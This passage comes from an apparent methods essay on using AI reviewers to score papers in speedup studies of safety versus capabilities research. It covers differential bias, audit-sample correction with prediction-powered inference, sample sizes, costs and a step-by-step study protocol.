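The large tests of AI reviewers mostly use general machine-learning papers, and LMCA covers single arguments. No one seems to have run a direct test on experimental safety papers yet, with safety experts grading enough papers of varying quality. The paper on traits is only one case, and its reviewer knew that an AI system had written it.

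### Making shadow evaluations a test of AI reviewers

The next shadow evaluations could fill this gap if they included good papers. For each unpublished question, researchers could collect the original paper, papers from stronger and weaker agents, and perhaps attempts by less experienced people. Experts who hadn't worked on the question would have to grade them without knowing who wrote which. The original authors could add detailed criticisms of the other papers, but they would recognise their own paper and might prefer its approach.

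AI reviewers would need to score the same versions before any of the papers or expert reviews became public, because a reviewer with web search could otherwise find the answers. The original paper on traits is now public, and Kirgis and colleagues have released the expert reviews, so their two cases no longer allow a clean test of a reviewer with web search.

If an AI reviewer's scores had a true correlation of 0.4 with the experts', a study would need about 47 independent papers for an 80% chance of detecting any correlation. Twelve questions with four papers each would give 48, which is just enough or slightly too few, since papers on the same question aren't fully independent. The two agent papers cost about $1,500 and $1,300 in model and computing fees. At that price, three agent papers for each of twelve questions would cost about $50,000. Expert time would be harder to find, because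 each careful review can take days.

Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, say their team plans to repeat the evaluations with more papers and newer models. They also want to bring in collaborators who disagree with them, since they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. In the new rounds, they could ask every reviewer, human or AI, to name the fault that most damages each paper. In the first round, the AI reviewer found many of the right faults, but its long lists didn't distinguish the ones that should have made the agents start again.

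## Using AI review scores in a speedup study

A speedup study compares the average scores of papers written with and without AI assistance. An AI reviewer that often misjudges single papers can still get these averages right if it overrates some papers in each group about as much as it underrates others. But if it consistently overrates the assisted papers, the study can reach the wrong conclusion about AI assistance, even if the reviewer usually agrees with experts.

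### Noise shrinks but bias stays

Researchers call the groups in an experiment its arms. In a simple model, a paper's score has three parts:

*AI score = quality + bias of the arm + noise*

Quality here means the average score that experts would give the paper. The bias of the arm is how far the AI reviewer overrates that arm's papers on average. Noise is everything else, including mistakes about single papers and random variation between runs. Subtracting the unassisted arm's average from the assisted arm's gives

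*difference in AI scores = difference in quality + (bias of assisted arm − bias of unassisted arm) + noise*

The term in brackets is the differential bias. Scoring more papers reduces the noise, and reviewing each paper several times reduces the part of the noise that varies between runs, but neither affects the differential bias.

Suppose unassisted researchers write 10 papers with an average quality of 5.0, and assisted researchers write 15 in the same time with an average quality of 4.5. One way to combine the number of papers with their average quality is to multiply them. Suppose also that an AI reviewer scores the unassisted papers correctly but overrates each assisted paper by 0.75 points.

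| | Unassisted arm | Assisted arm | Change in average quality | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 10 × 5.0 = 50 | 15 × 4.5 = 67.5 | −0.5 | 1.35 times |
| AI scores | 10 × 5.0 = 50 | 15 × 5.25 = 78.75 | +0.25 | 1.58 times |

The AI scores exaggerate the speedup and make a loss of quality look like a gain. The 0.75-point bias is hypothetical. In the simulated conference *LLM-REval*, papers written entirely by models scored 0.28 points higher than human-written ones. If that whole gap were bias, the AI scores in this example would give a speedup of 1.43.

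A larger study would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error. Suppose the arms contain 1,000 and 1,500 papers, and scores within each arm have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, about the same as a single reviewer's scores at NeurIPS in 2014. Treating the numbers of papers as exact, the AI scores would give a speedup of 1.58 with a 95% confidence interval from 1.54 to 1.61, far above the true value of 1.35.

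If a reviewer's scores are biased by the same amount in both arms, the difference in quality stays the same but the speedup changes. Adding two points to every paper's score would give a speedup of 1.39 times, and subtracting two would give 1.25. The choice of scale also affects the speedup, because multiplying the number of papers by their average quality treats one paper with a 6 as worth exactly two with a 3, and nobody designed conference scales to work that way. A study should therefore report the number of papers and their average quality as well as the product.

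### Comparing safety research with capabilities research

Chan and colleagues want AI companies to compare the speedups of safety and capabilities research. They consider tests of AI systems and staff surveys the easiest methods, and randomised trials much more work. They also suspect that safety research is harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure.

This difference in measurability could also distort the comparison. A company might measure its capabilities work with benchmarks and have an AI reviewer score its safety papers. Suppose AI speeds up the capabilities work 1.5 times, and the benchmarks measure this correctly. If the safety team has the results in the table, its true speedup is 1.35, but the AI reviewer's scores would put it at 1.58, so safety would seem to be pulling ahead when it is actually falling behind.

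Having the same AI reviewer score both safety and capabilities papers may help. If the capabilities researchers also went from 10 papers to 15 but kept their quality at 5.0, the reviewer's scores would give a speedup of 1.73 times for capabilities and 1.58 times for safety. Both figures are too high, but they are in the right order. Getting the order right depends on the bias being similar in both fields, which it might not be. For example, a safety paper that is mostly argument may give a language model more prose to polish than a report of benchmark results.

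### High agreement doesn't rule out bias

Researchers often compare an AI judge with a small sample of human ratings, report that the two agree well, and then run their statistical tests on the AI scores alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested this practice in simulations. The practice produced many false positives (statistically significant differences between groups that don't really differ). On rating scales, the risk of a false positive was highest when the usual measures of agreement were between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". The risk returned to normal only when agreement was above 0.99.

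Noise in a reviewer's scores can hide a small bias towards one group. A more accurate reviewer has less noise, so the same bias becomes statistically significant. The bias barely affects measures of agreement, because a shift of 0.2 points in one group is small compared with the differences between good and bad papers.

Arawjo also gives an example with real data, in which six language models scored 860 essays on four topics by American students learning English. Trained raters had already given the four topics nearly the same average scores (3.06 to 3.15 out of 5). The models' average scores agreed with the human ones at 0.66, which counts as "substantial". But the models overrated one topic by 0.15 points and underrated another by 0.06, and a test on their scores found a significant difference between topics (*p* = 0.0002). After Arawjo corrected the scores using 30 human-rated essays per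 topic, the difference was no longer significant (*p* = 0.31). Across 300 random choices of those essays, the corrected test gave a false positive 5% of the time, as a sound test should.

Bias can also hide a real improvement. In a second example, with invented data, a new version of a feedback tool was better by 1.5 points out of 25 but wrote shorter comments, and the AI judge favored longer comments. The AI scores showed no difference (−0.08 points). Correcting the scores with 15 human ratings per version gave an estimated gain of 1.43 points. A speedup study could miss an improvement in the same way if AI assistance helped researchers write shorter and clearer papers.

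### Correcting the scores with an audit sample

The correction requires an audit sample, a randomly drawn part of the papers that experts score as well. For each arm, the researchers calculate

*corrected average = experts' average on the audit sample + λ × (AI average on all papers − AI average on the audit sample)*

Statisticians call this design double sampling, because it takes an easy measurement of every item and a more laborious one of a random subset. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) develops a general version for machine-learning predictions, which gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about how the model makes its predictions.

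Suppose the AI reviewer gives 1,500 assisted papers an average of 5.25. Experts score an audit sample of 100 of them and give an average of 4.4, while the AI average for the same 100 is 5.05. The AI reviewer rated the sample slightly lower than the whole arm, so the experts' average is probably a little lower than it would be for all 1,500 papers. With λ = 0.5, the corrected average is 4.4 + 0.5 × (5.25 − 5.05) = 4.5. If the AI reviewer had scored every paper one point higher, both AI averages would have risen by a point and the corrected average would still be 4.5.

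The weight λ determines how much the AI scores count. At zero, the formula uses only the expert ratings. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the corrected average is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the AI scorer is biased. But a poorly chosen λ can make the average noisier. *PPI++* (2023) points out that the original method could do worse than human ratings alone when the predictions were inaccurate, and chooses λ from the data to avoid this.

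With the best λ, the variance of the corrected average is about

*s² × [r²/N + (1 − r²)/n]*

Here *N* is the number of papers in the arm, *n* is the number in the audit sample, which experts also score, *s* is the standard deviation of the expert scores, and *r* is the correlation between AI and expert scores within the arm. AI scores can predict a share *r²* of the variance in expert scores, and the sampling error from that share shrinks as *N* grows. Error from the remaining variance shrinks only as *n* grows.

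Without the AI scores, the variance would be *s²/n*. The audit sample is therefore worth as much as a larger number of expert scores:

*effective number of expert scores = n / (1 − r²(1 − n/N))*

If *N* is 1,000, *n* is 100 and *r* is 0.5, the 100 expert scores are equivalent to about 129 expert scores without AI scores. As the number of AI-scored papers grows, the gain approaches a factor of 1/(1 − *r²*), which is 1.3 at *r* = 0.5 and 2.8 at *r* = 0.8.

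Arawjo recommends an *r²* of at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and considers an AI judge not worth using below 0.2 (about 0.45). AI reviewers of machine-learning papers have mostly fallen short of the recommended level. In the tests described earlier, their scores correlated with a single human reviewer's at 0.42 or less, and the best correlation with the average of several reviewers was about 0.6. Nobody has measured the correlation for safety papers.

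*More power to you* (2023) applied the method to a randomised trial of a teaching programme, using human scores for about a third of the 1,361 student texts and statistical models to predict the scores of the rest. The estimated effect was close to the one from scoring every text by hand, but its confidence interval was about 36% wider. The human-scored third alone gave a similar estimate, but its interval was too wide for the effect to be statistically significant.

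### When the correction works

Experts have to audit a random sample of papers from each arm. If they read only papers that the AI reviewer scored highly, as at Agents4Science, the sample contains too many papers that it overrated. Letting experts pick papers that interest them could cause a different bias. Researchers also have to estimate a separate correction for each arm. In the example with 10 and 15 papers, the AI reviewer overrates the 25 papers by an average of 0.45 points. Subtracting 0.45 from every score would leave the false gain of 0.25 unchanged.

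Each arm needs its own audit even if AI and human scores correlate equally well in both. In *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (2026), ChatGPT scored 5,294 essays from a randomised trial, and its scores correlated with human scores at 0.58 in the control arm and 0.62 in the treatment arm. These similar correlations suggest that the AI scores were about equally noisy in both arms. But adding a constant to every AI score in one arm wouldn't change the correlation in that arm, so similar correlations are no evidence against a bias that differs between arms.

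The study also has to use expert ratings as its target. The correction changes the AI reviewer's average to what the experts' average would be. If the experts mark down prose that sounds machine-written, or miss invented results, the corrected average contains the same errors.

For a fixed number of expert reviews, reviewing many papers once gives a more precise average than reviewing half as many twice. By the variances Cortes and Lawrence estimated for NeurIPS, 50 papers with two reviews each would give an average with 50% more variance than 100 papers with one. Each expert should review papers from both arms, so that a harsh expert lowers both averages. A few papers still need a second review to show how well the experts agree.

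Corrections for yes-or-no decisions are more fragile. On ICLR 2025 papers, the AI Scientist's reviewer passed 83% of accepted papers and 52% of rejected ones. If it passes 60% of the papers from one arm of a study, the share of good papers is (0.60 − 0.52) / (0.83 − 0.52), or 26%. If it passes 63%, the share is 35%. The correction turns a three-point change in the AI reviewer's pass rate into a change of nearly ten points in the result, and it also magnifies errors in the 83% and 52% figures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) concludes that corrected AI decisions give more precise estimates than human decisions alone only under some conditions. Average scores are usually a better choice for a speedup study than a count of publishable papers.

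### What AI reviews save

AI grading costs far less than human grading. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, tested AI graders on four collections of work that experts had already scored. The table compares GPT-4.1 with non-experts. The error is the average distance from the expert score, as a percentage of the scoring scale.

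| | Cost, GPT-4.1 | Cost, one person | Time, GPT-4.1 | Time, one person | Error, GPT-4.1 | Error, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 school essays | $0.19 | $300 | 10 seconds | 5 hours | 13% | 16% |
| 48 biology answers | $0.16 | $240 | 16 seconds | 4 hours | 12% | 19% |

Only three people graded each collection, and the difference in error on the biology answers was not significant once the researchers allowed for differences between graders. None of the graded work was a research paper. The study also measured average error instead of correlation, so we can't use it to estimate how many expert reviews GPT-4.1 would save.

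For research papers, the AAAI conference's AI reviews cost under a dollar each. Suppose a careful expert review takes five hours at $100 an hour, or $500. The AI review is then at least 500 times cheaper, but a study that audits its scores saves far less than that, because it still needs the experts. Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the half-point drop in quality from the earlier example. With a standard deviation of 1.6 points, they would need about 160 expert scores in each arm without AI. This table gives the number needed with AI scores for every paper:

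| Correlation between AI and expert scores | 200 papers per arm | 1,000 papers per arm | Unlimited papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 154 | 138 | 134 |
| 0.5 | 150 | 125 | 120 |
| 0.6 | 144 | 109 | 102 |
| 0.8 | 118 | 64 | 58 |

At a correlation of 0.5 and with 1,000 papers per arm, expert reviews would cost $125,000 and AI reviews up to $2,000, together about a fifth less than the $160,000 for experts alone. The saving would be nearly three fifths at a correlation of 0.8, but only 6% at a correlation of 0.5 with 200 papers per arm. Making the AI reviews free would hardly change these savings. A more accurate AI reviewer would increase them much more, provided that the study has enough papers.

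The formula behind this table comes from Jane Paik Kim's *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), which uses it to plan studies. Kim warns that a small pilot study may overestimate the correlation, which would make the audit sample too small, and suggests planning with a cautious value. She also shows that experts can review fewer papers of a kind that the AI reviewer judges well. In her example, AI scores predict 80% of the variation in human ratings for one half of the items and 30% for the other. The most efficient design needs 33 human ratings from the first half and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. Auditing both halves at the same rate would take about 101, so the reduction is modest. A speedup study could similarly audit conceptual papers more heavily than engineering ones, as long as it weights the results to account for the different rates.

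### Problems with running the experiment

The scores are only one source of error. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run studies, mostly randomised trials, of how AI access changes human performance. The studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, which would give 55 papers in each arm if each participant wrote one. Even if experts reviewed every paper, a study of that size could reliably detect only drops of about 0.85 points or more, so it would probably miss the half-point drop.

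Having a few researchers write many papers each wouldn't fully solve this. The formulas above treat papers as independent, but papers by the same person tend to be similar in quality. If 20 people write 200 papers, the study may have little more information about the effect of AI than it would from 20 papers. AI reviews and a larger audit can't make up for having too few researchers.

Interviewees also worried about models that change during a study. One noticed that a publicly available model refused more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer accessible. If a model changes partway through a study, the early and late participants have effectively used different tools. Interviewees suggested that developers guarantee access to a fixed version until a study ends. An update could also shift the AI reviewer's scores, but researchers can avoid this by scoring all the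 papers together once they are finished.

People in the unassisted arm may secretly use AI. If a third of them did so as effectively as the assisted researchers, the measured difference between the arms would shrink by about a third. The experimenters suggested measures such as restricted laptops, monitoring, and an "amnesty" after the study in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. Researchers can then exclude the affected data, though excluding people can make the arms less comparable.

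Participants in a speedup study always know whether they have AI, and their expectations may affect how hard they work. Some interviewees recommended not telling the people who judge the results which arm each result came from, which is a partial remedy. Experts can review papers this way, but they may guess the arm from a paper's style.

### A protocol

A speedup study that uses AI review could proceed as follows:

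1. Fix the AI reviewer's model version, prompt and rubric before the study starts, along with the formula for the speedup. A simple prompt may be enough. In the RAND study, GPT-4.1's error in grading answers to harmful requests was 10% of the scale when it used the original rubric, 24% when another model had split the rubric into smaller criteria, and 44% when a model had rewritten it. If the prompt includes examples, they should be balanced. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) found that examples weighted towards acceptance raised measured accuracy on one benchmark by 26.8 points, while examples weighted towards rejection had no comparable effect. That was a yes-or-no judge, so scores may behave differently.

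2. Tune the reviewer only on papers from outside the study. Arawjo warns that even small changes to the prompt after looking at disagreements in the audit sample make the AI judge seem more accurate than it is, which spoils the correction.

3. Have a model rewrite the papers from both arms in one style, but keep the originals, since rewriting can also remove real improvements. In a test on summaries, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that longer ones really were better according to human raters, and that correcting for length made an AI judge worse at picking out the best. The study should therefore score both versions. Experts should read the originals if clear writing counts as part of quality, and the rewritten papers if it doesn't.

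4. Keep the AI reviewer away from the participants, so that they can't choose or revise drafts to suit it. Both arms should follow the same rule about which papers to submit, and they should submit before any scoring begins.

5. Score all the papers in random order with the same version of the reviewer, several times each if the scores vary between runs.

6. Draw a random audit sample separately from each arm. Arawjo recommends at least 30 papers per arm and gives no results below 15, but the table above suggests that detecting a half-point drop would usually take more than 100. The experts should have the code and logs, should not know the arm, and should give their scores before they see any AI review.

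7. Report the raw and corrected results side by side, with the AI reviewer's average error and its correlation with the experts in each arm, the effective number of expert scores, and the exact model and prompt. In the example with 1,000 and 1,500 papers, auditing 100 in each arm at a correlation of 0.5 would typically give a corrected speedup of about 1.35, with a confidence interval from 1.24 to 1.46. The raw result would be 1.58, with an interval from 1.54 to 1.61. Readers could then see that the narrower interval is the wrong one.
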